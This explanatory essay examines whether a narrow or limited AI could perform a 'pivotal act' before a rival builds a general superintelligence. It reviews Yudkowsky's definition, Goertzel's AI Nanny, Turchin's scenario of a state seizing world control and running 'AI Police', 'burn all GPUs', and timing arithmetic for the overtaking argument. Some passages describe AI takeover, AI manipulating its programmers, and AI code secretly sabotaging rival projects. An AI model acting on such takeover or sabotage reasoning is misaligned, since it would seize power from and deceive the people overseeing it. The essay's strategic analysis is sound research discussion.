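# Can a narrow AI carry out a pivotal act before a general superintelligence arrives?

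## What a pivotal act is and why a narrow AI was proposed for it

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is an action that greatly and lastingly improves humanity's chances. It usually means stopping everyone else from building an unsafe superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined the term. Some people who think such an act is necessary hope that a specialised or deliberately limited AI could carry it out, since a limited system should be easier to make safe. Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a guardian system that would hold superintelligence back until people understood it better, is an older, related proposal. The main objection, known as the overtaking argument, is that a rival's general superintelligence would arrive while one group was still building its limited system. Other critics object to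 any single developer taking such a step on everybody's behalf.

### Four basic terms

A narrow AI is highly capable in one domain or task but not in most others. AlphaGo, the example in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), plays the board game Go better than any human but is not competent at anything else. AlphaFold, a scientific example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates it above the most capable scientists at that task.

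Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. The same program would win strategy games, diagnose diseases and analyse poetry. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set the threshold at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so they expect the first AGI to be far better than people at many things.

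A superintelligence is a general system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard. They require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They exclude AlphaGo and AlphaFold because each is superhuman in only one domain.

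Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its builders intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives the example of telling an AI to paint one car pink. An aligned system would paint one car and stop, but a misaligned one might try to make as many pink cars as possible, turning everything within reach into them.

### A guarded definition

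Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky calls it a guarded term, meaning one that readers should refuse to stretch. He expects that people who have argued that X is important, and then learn that it matters less than they thought, will be tempted to insist that X is still "relevant" by some roundabout path rather than drop it.

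He gives the example of a funder who offers grants for AI safety. An applicant would rather write a paper that is sure to get finished, such as one on driverless vehicles and unemployed truckers. When asked what this has to do with human survival, the applicant answers that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an arms race over AI. Each of these claims may be true, but truckers' jobs are one small influence among many, so their effect on human survival is tiny.

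Yudkowsky applies the same test to an AI so isolated that it can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems its operators chose beforehand. It could greatly advance mathematics, which is useful to alignment researchers, but the danger from AI would be the same the day after. He allows that someone might find a clever use for it that changes this, in which case MIRI would make it a research priority.

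Curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and proving the Riemann hypothesis therefore do not count as pivotal acts. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology is a borderline case. Potential pivotal acts include enhancing human intelligence well beyond its present maximum and using a limited AI to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising.

### The deck of cards

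Yudkowsky explains why so many impressive events fail the test by comparing AI development to dealing cards from a deck. Most of the cards are ordinary systems such as chess programs, trading software and voice assistants. A few are superintelligences, with red aces for good ones and black aces for catastrophic ones. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it.

Companies may well build voice assistants before general AI, but it would still be possible to build general AI afterwards. This answers the common reassurance that companies will build voice assistants because consumers want those and not general AI.

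An act is pivotal if it changes which strategy is best afterward, so an act can be worth doing without being pivotal. Raising the chance that a future superintelligence is beneficial from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would not, even though Arbital calls that improvement highly desirable, and neither would slowing AI development by 1%. Permanently preventing any superintelligence from being built would be hugely significant but not necessarily good, since it would also rule out beneficial ones.

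### How the meaning shifted

Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered disasters as well as rescues, so an AI destroying humanity also counted as a pivotal event. People could give wildly different answers when asked how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. In November 2021, Yudkowsky agreed to a change in the Arbital text that limited "pivotal act" to good events. Bad ones are now called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant event" covers both. Older discussions use the old sense.

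A looser usage developed alongside the official one. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled first hearing the term in 2020 and seeing it spread quickly after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. Most people seemed to have learned it from context without reading the definition. They were using it for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Raemon considers this a mistake, and the same danger returns when such a delay ends.

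One reply to the post argues that a delay does count as pivotal if somebody also has a plan for turning the extra time into lasting safety, and this seems right. If the plan needs six years, a six-year delay is enough. The exception matters for proposals to have an AI shut down rival projects, because a shutdown alone only causes a delay.

In debates over pivotal acts, people usually mean an act that would end the acute risk period, the time during which some developer could cause a catastrophe by building an unsafe general system. Yudkowsky thinks someone must act because of a forecast, which the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes. Once developers can build AGI and scale it to dangerous levels, he expects that very few of them will have it for three months to two years at best. Those few might agree to hold back. After that, he expects that too many developers will have the code and one of them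 will scale it to a dangerous level.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The pivotal act that Arbital describes in most detail is to upload human researchers and run them at high speed, which does not itself stop anyone from building a superintelligence. It starts with an AI that can design and deploy molecular nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) but is not allowed to model human minds in great detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, quickly and with as little error as possible. The AI must do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The operators then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

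At that rate, an uploaded researcher gets through a century of thought in under four days and about 830 years in a calendar month. Together, the fifty do more than 41,000 years of work in that month, while a thousand ordinary researchers would do about 83. The uninterrupted time each researcher has probably matters more than the total. A group with centuries available can work on an approach for forty years, find that it fails, and start again, and others have time to check every step.

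Even with the uploads, the fifty researchers might fail to solve the alignment problem, and another developer could still draw a black ace. But the uploads give the researchers nearly unlimited time to check their work before anyone else has moved far, whereas without them they would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed. Cards are still being dealt from the deck, but most of the remaining aces are now red. The act also passes the test that the trucking paper failed, because these would be the only uploads in existence rather than one more contribution to a large pool.

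The speed-up applies only to the researchers' thinking, so they would experience a one-month experiment on an ordinary computer as an 830-year wait. The speed-up would therefore help most if alignment is mainly a theoretical problem. Genewein and colleagues also caution that even a superintelligence might not be able to upload human brains, which Yudkowsky's proposal requires of a more limited system.

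### Why limit the system at all

A limited system is appealing because fewer abilities should mean fewer ways to go wrong. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that every additional capability a developer has to align adds some difficulty and more points of failure. A weak system still needs careful design, and it should fail safely if it turns out much smarter than its builders planned.

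Arbital's *Minimality principle* turns the same idea into a rule for choosing a plan. The first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. Danger is judged by the kind of thinking the plan requires of the AI, not by how alarming its physical steps look. A plan that relies on nanotechnology could therefore be safer than one that relies on persuading governments, since persuasion requires a good model of human minds. The rule also applies inside the system, where most searches for a solution should stay within one domain, and searches across all domains should be rare, visible to operators and run only with their approval.

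The AI in the uploading example follows this pattern. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes such a system, which is extremely good with material objects and technology but does not model minds beyond a short approved list. It is less able to manipulate its programmers because it lacks a detailed model of them, and it should find self-improvement harder because it has little insight into minds like its own. Yudkowsky considers it one of the few candidates that are safer to build and could still do something game-changing, but he calls the restriction very severe because it rules out several obvious ways for the AI to help with alignment. A commenter on Arbital objected that it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, and that a system that becomes dangerous only when it starts thinking about people probably has a deeper fault that will show up some other way.

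According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is whether there is a pivotal act such that an AI able to do it, but not certain other things, would be much safer to build. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Google Maps is safe, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but neither can carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky sees the difficulty as that most interesting tasks require general cognitive abilities.

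### Two meanings of "narrow"

A "narrow" AI for a pivotal act can mean either of two quite different systems. One is narrow in the sense defined above, competent in a single domain. AlphaFold, for example, cannot plan a cyberattack or deceive its operators because it has no ability in those areas.

The other machine is a general system that its builders use for one job, which Yudkowsky calls a task-directed AGI. Unlike an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own initiative, it follows a series of human orders, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort, and it can check with its users before and during the work. Arbital gives several reasons why this may be safer, including that it is simpler to describe how to cure cancer without harming patients than to describe everything people value. Yudkowsky thinks this approach might reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult"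 to "insanely difficult". Whoever gives the orders would also face continuing temptation.

Engineers have to design the limits on an AGI and then keep them in place, whereas AlphaFold is narrow without any extra work by its makers. Yudkowsky points out in Arbital's *Limited AGI* that an AGI has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes. Both abilities come from the same general machinery, so a builder cannot simply make the system good at one and poor at the other.

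In its outline of how the future might go well, MIRI (2017) itself hoped for a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned general system with only the capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. (Some readers misread this as "minimally aligned", which means nearly the opposite.) The AI in the uploading example is not narrow either. It may know little about minds, but it must surpass every human specialist in chemistry, engineering and computing.

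Much of the disagreement over pivotal acts arises because people have different kinds of AI in mind. A developer could in principle build a single-domain system before anyone has AGI, but it might not be strong enough to carry out a pivotal act. A task-directed AGI might well be strong enough, but it is itself an AGI, so it can only come before someone else's unsafe system. The plan therefore depends on its builders' lead, which is how long the next developer would take to reach the same capability. In that time, they would have to limit the system, test it and complete the act.

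## The case that a narrow system could act first

In 2011 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and company founder, made the best-known early proposal for using a limited AI to hold back more dangerous ones. His "AI Nanny" would be a general system, not a narrow one, and would watch over the world for up to 200 years. Alexey Turchin, who writes on catastrophic risks, later tried to adapt the proposal so that a much simpler system could do the same job. Turchin's version is the most detailed account of how narrow AI might act before anybody has AGI.

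### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, started from five premises: nobody can realistically halt technological progress; as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less skill and money; it also gets harder to monitor what they are developing; a guardian AI would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good future by itself; and a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. Goertzel did not expect countries to hold back voluntarily. If the United States stopped developing AI, he thought China and Russia would treat that as an opportunity instead of following its example.

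The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a great many robots. Its builders would give it fixed goals: to help end disease and scarcity, block technologies that threatened its work, and avoid anything a strong majority of people would oppose. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. It would be strongly inhibited from changing these goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. Goertzel thought a determined effort could produce such a system in a couple of decades. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considers a version that would prevent superintelligence permanently.

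One objection is that the nanny would itself be a superintelligence, or close to one. Goertzel called its advantage over people modest, but he also compared it to the advantage of humans over apes. Its builders would then face the problem they hoped to postpone. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) report in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made this criticism, arguing that making the nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI.

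Goertzel had already heard a stronger version of this objection, that the nanny would be harder to build than a friendly self-improving AI. He found it wholly implausible because a self-improving AI has to preserve its goals every time it rewrites itself, while the nanny would not rewrite itself in any radical way. This reply is fair but covers only part of the problem. Goertzel admitted that there is no perfect way to specify the nanny's goals. He also imagined someone discovering a fatal flaw in the approach shortly after launch, when nobody could undo it, and he offered no remedy.

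Another response is to build a less intelligent system. Turchin and his co-authors describe four levels of AI Nanny, of which Goertzel's is the highest. The lowest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving systems. Between them are a large system that relies more on stored knowledge than on reasoning, and a network of narrow AIs that act as police. Turchin and his co-authors hope that some system in this range would be strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control.

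### An AI that exists and does not exist

*Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin's earlier paper on the police network from 2018, assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe. By normal safety standards, then, nobody should build AGI, just as engineers do not build a reactor if they cannot predict its chain reaction. But one group's restraint would not stop the others. No authority can monitor every laboratory, and Turchin thought a global agreement unlikely while the United States and China were racing. He also believed that people would need powerful AI to protect themselves from other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics.

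Turchin describes this dilemma using TRIZ, a method of solving engineering problems by finding the contradiction at their core. Here, AGI must "exist and non-exist simultaneously". He offers three ways to resolve the contradiction. An AI could lack agency and work only as an extension of a human mind. It could be an uploaded human, and so not wholly artificial. Or it could lack general intelligence and make up for this with enormous amounts of data and other resources. He develops this third option.

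His main historical example is the machine Alan Turing designed to break the German Enigma cipher. It could only generate and test guesses about the code, yet it gave the Allies a huge advantage in information. People did everything else, including deciding what to do with the decoded messages.

### From secret advantage to worldwide monitoring

Turchin's plan has four steps. First, a state gains a decisive advantage through narrow AI and knows it has one. Second, it uses the advantage to take control of the world. Third, it sets up a global surveillance system, which he calls AI Police, to watch for unauthorised AI research and other sources of catastrophe. Finally, it either bans advanced AI research or lets it continue slowly along some safe path.

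Turchin expects the first step inside the intelligence service of a nuclear power, most likely the United States or China. These agencies already have money, data, sensors and skilled staff. He estimates that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has around 40,000 employees and a budget of around $10 billion a year. An agency can also read everything companies and universities publish while keeping its own results secret, so he thinks it would always be ahead of public knowledge. The advantage would probably come from combining many narrow systems, such as tools for searching large databases, breaking codes, forecasting and helping groups of analysts think together.

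Turchin wants the state to gain an information advantage first because a country can be far ahead without knowing it. The United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s, but in 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret, which left real Soviet progress unclear. A state that can see what its rivals have avoids this uncertainty. Allied codebreakers could guess that they were ahead because the Axis powers had not switched to harder codes, which they would have done if they had similar machines. Turchin thinks such an advantage could allow an "almost peaceful" takeover, in which rivals give in and accept inspections because they know they would lose, though they might need a convincing demonstration first.

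Information also makes the third step easier. An agency that can watch foreign governments can use much the same tools to watch AI researchers. The AI Police would operate in every research centre capable of dangerous work and look for early warning signs. A program that was only good at military strategy would be useless for this, so the winning state would have to invent a monitoring system quickly. Turchin himself worries about the AI Police because centralised systems often have a blind spot at their centre.

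Turchin also acknowledges that any advantage would be temporary and might last no more than a year, so the state would have to take control and have its monitoring in place before it ended. He warns that a state that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and that success might produce a totalitarian or thoroughly corrupt world government. He thinks the people who seized power would be more likely to have nationalist or sectarian aims than to care about AI safety, but he expects them to restrict other AI projects anyway once they had seen what AI could do.

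Turchin writes that the plan "is not what we recommend" and presents it as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent. He would much prefer countries to set up a United Nations committee on global risks, though he thinks it too would need AI Police. But he concludes that, whatever the risks, this approach could be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence.

### Prevailing without self-improvement

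The plan requires an AI that can change the balance of world power but does not improve itself. Turchin's reasons for thinking this possible come partly from *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (AlexMennen, 2017), which compares two thresholds. An AI crosses the first when it becomes so much better than people at designing AI that it sets off an intelligence explosion, with each system building a more capable successor. It crosses the second when it becomes so much better than humanity at shaping the world that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to impose its will on everyone else. An AI that crossed the second threshold before the first could prevail without an intelligence explosion.

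Whether a narrow system could act before general superintelligence arrives depends on which skills are easier to automate. In 2017 AI systems could not do AI research well, so it seemed possible that it would be one of their hardest tasks and that an AI might become superhuman at some other kind of engineering first. This part of the argument is much weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

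AlexMennen also describes a case where an AI could build a better successor but chooses not to, because it cannot ensure the successor would share its goals. This is more likely if nobody has explicitly specified the AI's goals, as is true of most current systems. The case does little to help Turchin's plan, since an AI able to reason this way would hardly be narrow.

The post is about the danger from a hostile AI, but Turchin applies its reasoning to a plan that people would carry out. Some of its conclusions support that plan. An AI that has not gone through an intelligence explosion would exceed human abilities by less than one that has, so people could monitor and contain it more easily. It would also be less able to exploit any gap between the goals it was given and the goals its builders meant. But a smaller advantage also makes a takeover more likely to fail. And because the advantage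 would build up slowly, several AIs might gain it over humans without any of them gaining it over the others, whereas a pivotal act needs one holder who can stop everyone else.

In the comments on the post, Turchin argued that AI was already superhuman at chess and Go, and that military planning and geopolitics could be treated as similar games. Other readers disagreed. One pointed out that the possible moves in politics are either undefined or far too numerous. Another suspected that governments were already using narrow AI to help their strategists, so an AI would have to beat people and machines working together.

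A third said that the hard part was describing the conflict. He cited Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who uses computer models to forecast conflicts and once recommended that Israel and the Palestinians share their tourism revenue. A game-playing program would not find that move unless a person had already thought of it. Turchin agreed that nobody could yet model geopolitics as a whole, but thought that a smaller model might still be useful. His 2018 paper says that a perfect model of the world is unlikely without AGI. If so, the most powerful kind of strategic AI on his list probably could not come before AGI.

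A more modest claim avoids this difficulty by leaving the strategy to people. The wiki page *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes Eric Drexler, who is known for his work on nanotechnology. He finds it extremely implausible that humanity will encounter high-level AI without first having AI that could be decisive in the hands of ingenious, well-resourced people. Even a sudden jump in AI capability would probably come after slower progress had already changed the world a great deal.

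The position is strongest in this form because the AI has to supply only what its users lack. But Drexler claims only that the decisive tools would arrive before AGI. They might arrive years before it or only weeks before, and their owners might use them for something other than a pivotal act.

### Major and decisive advantages

Sotala (2016) argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI needs only an offensive capability that overcomes humanity's defences, not superiority at everything. Defenders have to stop every attack, but an attacker has to succeed only once. If attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one crucial area might be enough. In the abstract of his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala writes that such capabilities could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence.

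A pivotal act meant to save the world is harder than this suggests, because it has to avoid killing people. Sotala points out that an AI with no concern for human life could use crude, destructive methods, whereas one with this constraint might need more sophisticated abilities.

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) distinguishes two levels of power. A decisive strategic advantage is enough for complete world domination, a definition he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A major strategic advantage is enough to threaten a global catastrophe, meaning at least ten million deaths. Turchin puts most of his narrow systems in the major category, and adds that a smaller advantage makes the attempt riskier and possibly more violent. This undermines Turchin's plan, because a state could have enough power to cause a catastrophe but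 not enough to make everyone else stop building AI.

Turchin also credits Sotala with the view that a decisive advantage requires superintelligence, but Sotala's scenarios support Turchin's case more than this suggests. In one, a company follows the advice of its strategy AI until nobody can stop it, while code written by the AI secretly sabotages rival AI projects. In Sotala's view, a few crucial capabilities are enough for a decisive advantage. However, Sotala mostly has in mind an AGI with uneven abilities, which is still a general system.

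### Asking only for a tool

In a milder proposal, a narrow AI supplies one useful tool and people do the rest. The tool might speed up alignment research, and a wiki entry on pivotal acts lists solving alignment faster than humans can as an example. Turchin's paper mentions software that helps groups reason and forecast together, including Arbital. The tool could also be brain emulation. Turchin and colleagues imagine a human upload, running at high speed, who would govern the world as an "AI king" and prevent anyone from creating other AIs. They acknowledge this would be controversial, and Turchin considered uploads a more remote prospect than narrow AI.

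Mathematical proofs have attracted particular interest because a computer can check them, so no one has to trust the AI. Yudkowsky would make theorem-proving AI a research priority if anyone found a pivotal use for it. To illustrate such a use, he imagined aliens who would trade an aligned superintelligence for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Someone might then build a shallow system that memorised a vast number of proof patterns and searched through them, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure this would work, because human mathematicians draw on the same general reasoning they use to make tools and deal with other people, and a powerful prover might acquire those abilities too.

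azsantosk (2022), who quotes these remarks in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, tried to find a pivotal act for such a system. The prover would also need to be good at computer science problems that people can define formally. Its owners would use it to make money in fields such as finance and materials science, with $100 billion or more as the target in an earlier version of the plan. They would then fund an intelligence organisation to monitor dangerous AGI research. The post puts the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. The prover could help with intelligence gathering, including codebreaking. Eventually the organisation would seek international recognition, persuade developers to stop and support a ban, perhaps with advanced chips going only to closely monitored cloud providers.

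The prover contributes least to the last stage, the one that would make the act pivotal, and azsantosk admits to having thought much less about that stage. One commenter observed that the proposal was two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with it. azsantosk agreed, and accepted that a very rich backer could fund the second plan without waiting for any AI. General models have since produced major results in mathematics and cryptography, so the technical part looks less speculative than it did in 2022, but the political part would still depend on governments and developers agreeing to stop.

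### The timing premise

Turchin's plan also depends on the claim in his conclusion that "narrow AI is advancing while AGI is lagging." That described the field in 2018, and his examples of strong AI included AlphaZero, which plays board games, and Chinese face-recognition software. Even then he expected only a small window of opportunity, because competition was fierce and AGI was coming. General models now lead in many of the tasks he gave to specialised systems, so an agency with a secret collection of narrow tools has no clear head start over a company with one general model.

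Turchin was less confident within a year. In 2019, he and his colleagues wrote that the opportunity to build an AI Nanny as an international project "may be lost", because many large companies were pursuing their own projects, and because hardware and published research were widely available. They still hoped that collaborations such as the Partnership on AI, an industry body, might revive it. They also warned that merely intending to build an AI that would take over the world could provoke other countries to attack first. They suggested teams of humans and AIs, or Drexler's idea of many separate AI services, as more ethical options, and said the final choice would depend partly on how fast AI progressed.

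A reader had raised the timing problem in 2011, in a comment under Goertzel's article. The reader wrote that while Goertzel was working out how to build his nanny, someone else would be building an AGI, and several competing AGIs would probably appear at around the same time. Yudkowsky's objection to narrow systems goes further, because he denies that a system weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act, however early it arrived.

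## The argument that a general system would arrive first

The overtaking argument combines two objections to using a narrow AI for a pivotal act. The strength objection is that any system weak enough to be safe is too weak to stop other people from building a superintelligence. The timing objection is that even if a safe narrow system could be strong enough, a rival would have a general superintelligence before the narrow system finished its job. Yudkowsky holds both objections, but they have to be tested with different evidence. Building a safe narrow system that was strong enough would disprove the strength objection, but the system could still arrive too late.

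### Six claims

In 2023 Bensinger set out the MIRI-style case for expecting a catastrophe as a list of numbered premises, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, so that critics could say which ones they doubted. The overtaking argument fits the same format:

1. Soon after one developer can build a dangerous general system, many others will be able to.
2. If many developers can, at least one will do so without adequate safeguards.
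3. Someone must therefore stop all the others before the first of them gets there.
4. Stopping them takes abilities that people do not have, or they would do it now without AI.
5. Any system with those abilities is dangerous unless its builders have aligned it.
6. Some rival will have a general superintelligence before anyone can build a narrow system with those abilities and finish using it.

Claims 4 and 5 make up the strength objection, and claim 6 is the timing objection. Both objections depend on the first three claims, because without them nobody would need to carry out a pivotal act.

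Bensinger supports the first claim by noting that other groups did not need ten years to match GPT-3 or ChatGPT. For the second, he points out that plenty of incautious people think alignment is silly. He expects trouble from such developers within a few months or years of the first AGI able to do scientific work, unless a pivotal act or a strictly enforced global ban prevents it. The record shows that competitors quickly copy a commercial product, but it is a less certain guide to how quickly they would match a system whose first owner keeps it secret.

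### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky makes the strength objection in seven of the numbered points of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he posted in June 2022. He first argues that there is a deadline, because the chips that AI needs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, because smaller groups would become able to build AGI with less and less computing power. Removing the deadline would require stopping progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

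Building a weak system does not remove this deadline. Yudkowsky argues that a sponge is very safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later, when it catches up with the leader. People often ask him why developers can't use AI only for some harmless-sounding task. He answers that such a task usually either requires powerful and dangerous thinking or fails to stop the other laboratory. For example, he thinks that using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments would be nice but would not stop other laboratories.

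In the essay, Yudkowsky puts the time available at six months in some places and at one, two or three years in others. He derives none of these figures, so they are better read as a rough indication of scale than as a forecast.

Yudkowsky uses the example "burn all GPUs" to show how much power a pivotal act needs. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that developers use to train and run most AI systems. The AI would design self-replicating, molecular-scale machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU but nothing else. Yudkowsky does not recommend this, because the machines would have to find their targets in an extremely complicated environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to align. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power required, and says he has in mind an act that would be easier to align, which he does not name. He expects every real pivotal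 act to be politically unacceptable, so he uses an example he does not endorse to discuss the scale of the problem without defending a plan.

Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposals for safe AI. He asks how anyone could use a given proposal to align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. Many proposals fail, either because the system could not do anything so powerful or because a system that could would not be easy to align. But the test depends on his estimate of how powerful an act is needed. If monitoring a few chip factories were enough to stop dangerous projects, a much weaker system might pass.

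Yudkowsky concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out, that would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and that people cannot already do today. He argues that rival developers do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them, so beating them takes a system that can find solutions its owners were nowhere near finding. Andrew Critch, who opposes planning for pivotal acts, quotes this passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and believes it is correct.

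The third condition is less strict than it looks, because a fairly weak system could be enough to carry out the act even though nobody can do so now. An AI might supply speed or quantity instead of a new kind of ability. For instance, people can already read satellite images and financial records, but they cannot read all of them. Political conditions also change, so governments might later accept measures they would refuse today.

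### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky thinks strong systems are dangerous because different abilities come from the same machinery, as he argued about limited AGI. Any system that drives red cars well will also be able to drive blue ones. Builders might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability. He thinks the same applies to inventing powerful technology and outwitting people, because the methods that training finds most easily for the first will also work for the second.

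It would also be hard to train an AI for a pivotal act through practice. An AI can learn a game by playing it millions of times, but no one could let it fail a million times at building nanotechnology, and people would notice a thousand failed attempts to burn all GPUs. The system would have to succeed at something far from anything it met in training, so its abilities and its alignment would both have to generalise that far.

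He compares such a system to the core of a nuclear reactor. The system could kill everyone and, unlike a sponge, would be safe only as long as its builders' design kept working.

Claim 5 allows for a strong system that its builders have aligned, so the argument depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he finds the possibility plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it. If Shah is right, the strength objection is much weaker, but this adds little to the case for narrow AI, because developers who can align powerful general systems have less reason to restrict themselves to a single domain.

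### What MIRI expected in 2017

MIRI gave a brief version of the timing objection in its 2017 fundraising post, which reasoned backwards from a good long-term future to the steps needed to reach it. Humanity would first need a stable period in which to decide what it wanted. To get that, somebody would have to end the acute risk period, probably with some new technology. MIRI thought several future technologies might be powerful enough, but it expected AGI to arrive before any of them, whether a small startup or a large international collaboration built it.

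If that is right, people would need AGI's help to invent a tool strong enough to stop AI development, so the tool could not come before AGI, as the narrow plan requires it to. MIRI did not argue for this expectation in the post, and admitted that it had not yet written up much of its thinking in detail. It also described the sequence as its main success scenario and thought less likely routes still deserved some effort.

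MIRI's plan has a timing problem too. It needed a project with good security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe any project met all its conditions. It also expected that aligning most kinds of AGI after building them would delay developers by several years. Yudkowsky later estimated, in the passage quoted earlier, that the first developers would have between three months and two years. A team that started on alignment only after building its AGI would run out of time, even with a task-directed system. MIRI has since put its effort into policy.

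### The timing condition

The timing objection can be written as an inequality. Let B be the time it takes to build the narrow system, D the time it takes to carry out the act with it, and G the time until any rival has a general superintelligence. B and G both start today, and D starts when the system is ready. The plan works only if:

**B + D < G**

Suppose building the narrow system takes 24 months (B), carrying out the act takes another 12 (D), and the first rival has a general superintelligence in month 30 (G). The builders would finish their system six months before the rival, but they would not complete the act until month 36, six months too late. To succeed, they would have to cut more than six months from building or acting, or delay the rival by more than six months.

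The three quantities can affect one another. The builders might shorten D by preparing for the act while they are still working on the system, for example by negotiating inspection rights. An act that began by closing the largest computing centres might immediately slow the nearest rival and so lengthen G. But rivals who heard about the project might copy it or hurry, which would shorten G.

Faster progress in AI can make the plan fall further short. Suppose better methods halve both B and G, to 12 and 15 months. If the act depends on laws, factories or police work, D may stay at 12 months. The plan then takes 24 months but the general system arrives in 15, so the plan is nine months too late instead of six.

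Nobody knows in advance how long the plan will take or when the rival will arrive, and a plan that is faster on average can still be risky. Suppose the plan takes 18, 24 or 36 months and the rival arrives in month 20, 30 or 40, with each outcome equally likely and the two independent. The plan takes 26 months on average and the rival takes 30, but the rival arrives first in three of the nine combinations, so the plan fails a third of the time.

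### The effect of several rivals

G depends on whichever rival arrives first, so the number of rivals matters. Suppose five rivals each have a 20% chance of building a superintelligence before the narrow system has done its work. If their chances are independent, the probability that all five are too slow is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 67%. With ten such rivals, it would be about 89%. To keep the overall risk from five rivals to 10%, each one's chance would have to be about 2%.

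Real developers read the same papers, buy similar chips and hire one another's staff, so their chances of success are not independent. A discovery that helps one is likely to help the rest. If they all succeeded or failed together, the risk from five rivals would be 20%, the same as from one.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the whole field advances quickly, and that each rival has a 50% chance of arriving in time if it does and a 10% chance otherwise. Any single rival's chance is still 20% overall, but the chance that at least one arrives in time is now about 55%.

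Positive correlation therefore makes it less likely that anybody overtakes the plan, but more likely that several rivals do so at once, in which case delaying the leader would gain very little time. The correlation could also be negative. If one developer can succeed only by hiring the researchers another one needs, success for one makes success for the other less likely, and the risk could be higher than 67%.

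### Could an AI invent things without planning like an agent?

*Ngo and Yudkowsky on Alignment Difficulty* records two conversations from September 2021 in which Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, tested the strength objection in detail. Ngo thought that AI could come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less "agentic", meaning it would have fewer large-scale aims and less ability to pursue them over long periods. Such a system might make a breakthrough in alignment research before any AI was good enough at seeking power to be dangerous.

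Ngo argued that people combine intelligence with a desire for power because they evolved in harsh surroundings and in societies that rewarded power. Evolution hardly shaped their brains for science. He thought that training a neural network on scientific questions should encourage power-seeking much less. He cited GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, which could do some reasoning but lost coherence in longer tasks. He suggested that an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might analyse data superbly but forget what it was doing if left running for a month.

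Yudkowsky replied that abilities look more separate than they are to someone who doesn't know how they work. Human ancestors evolved to chip flint handaxes and outmanoeuvre each other, and the same kind of brain went on to build nuclear power plants. Ngo answered that ignorance can also have the opposite effect and make people lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that any creature that can see can also hear.

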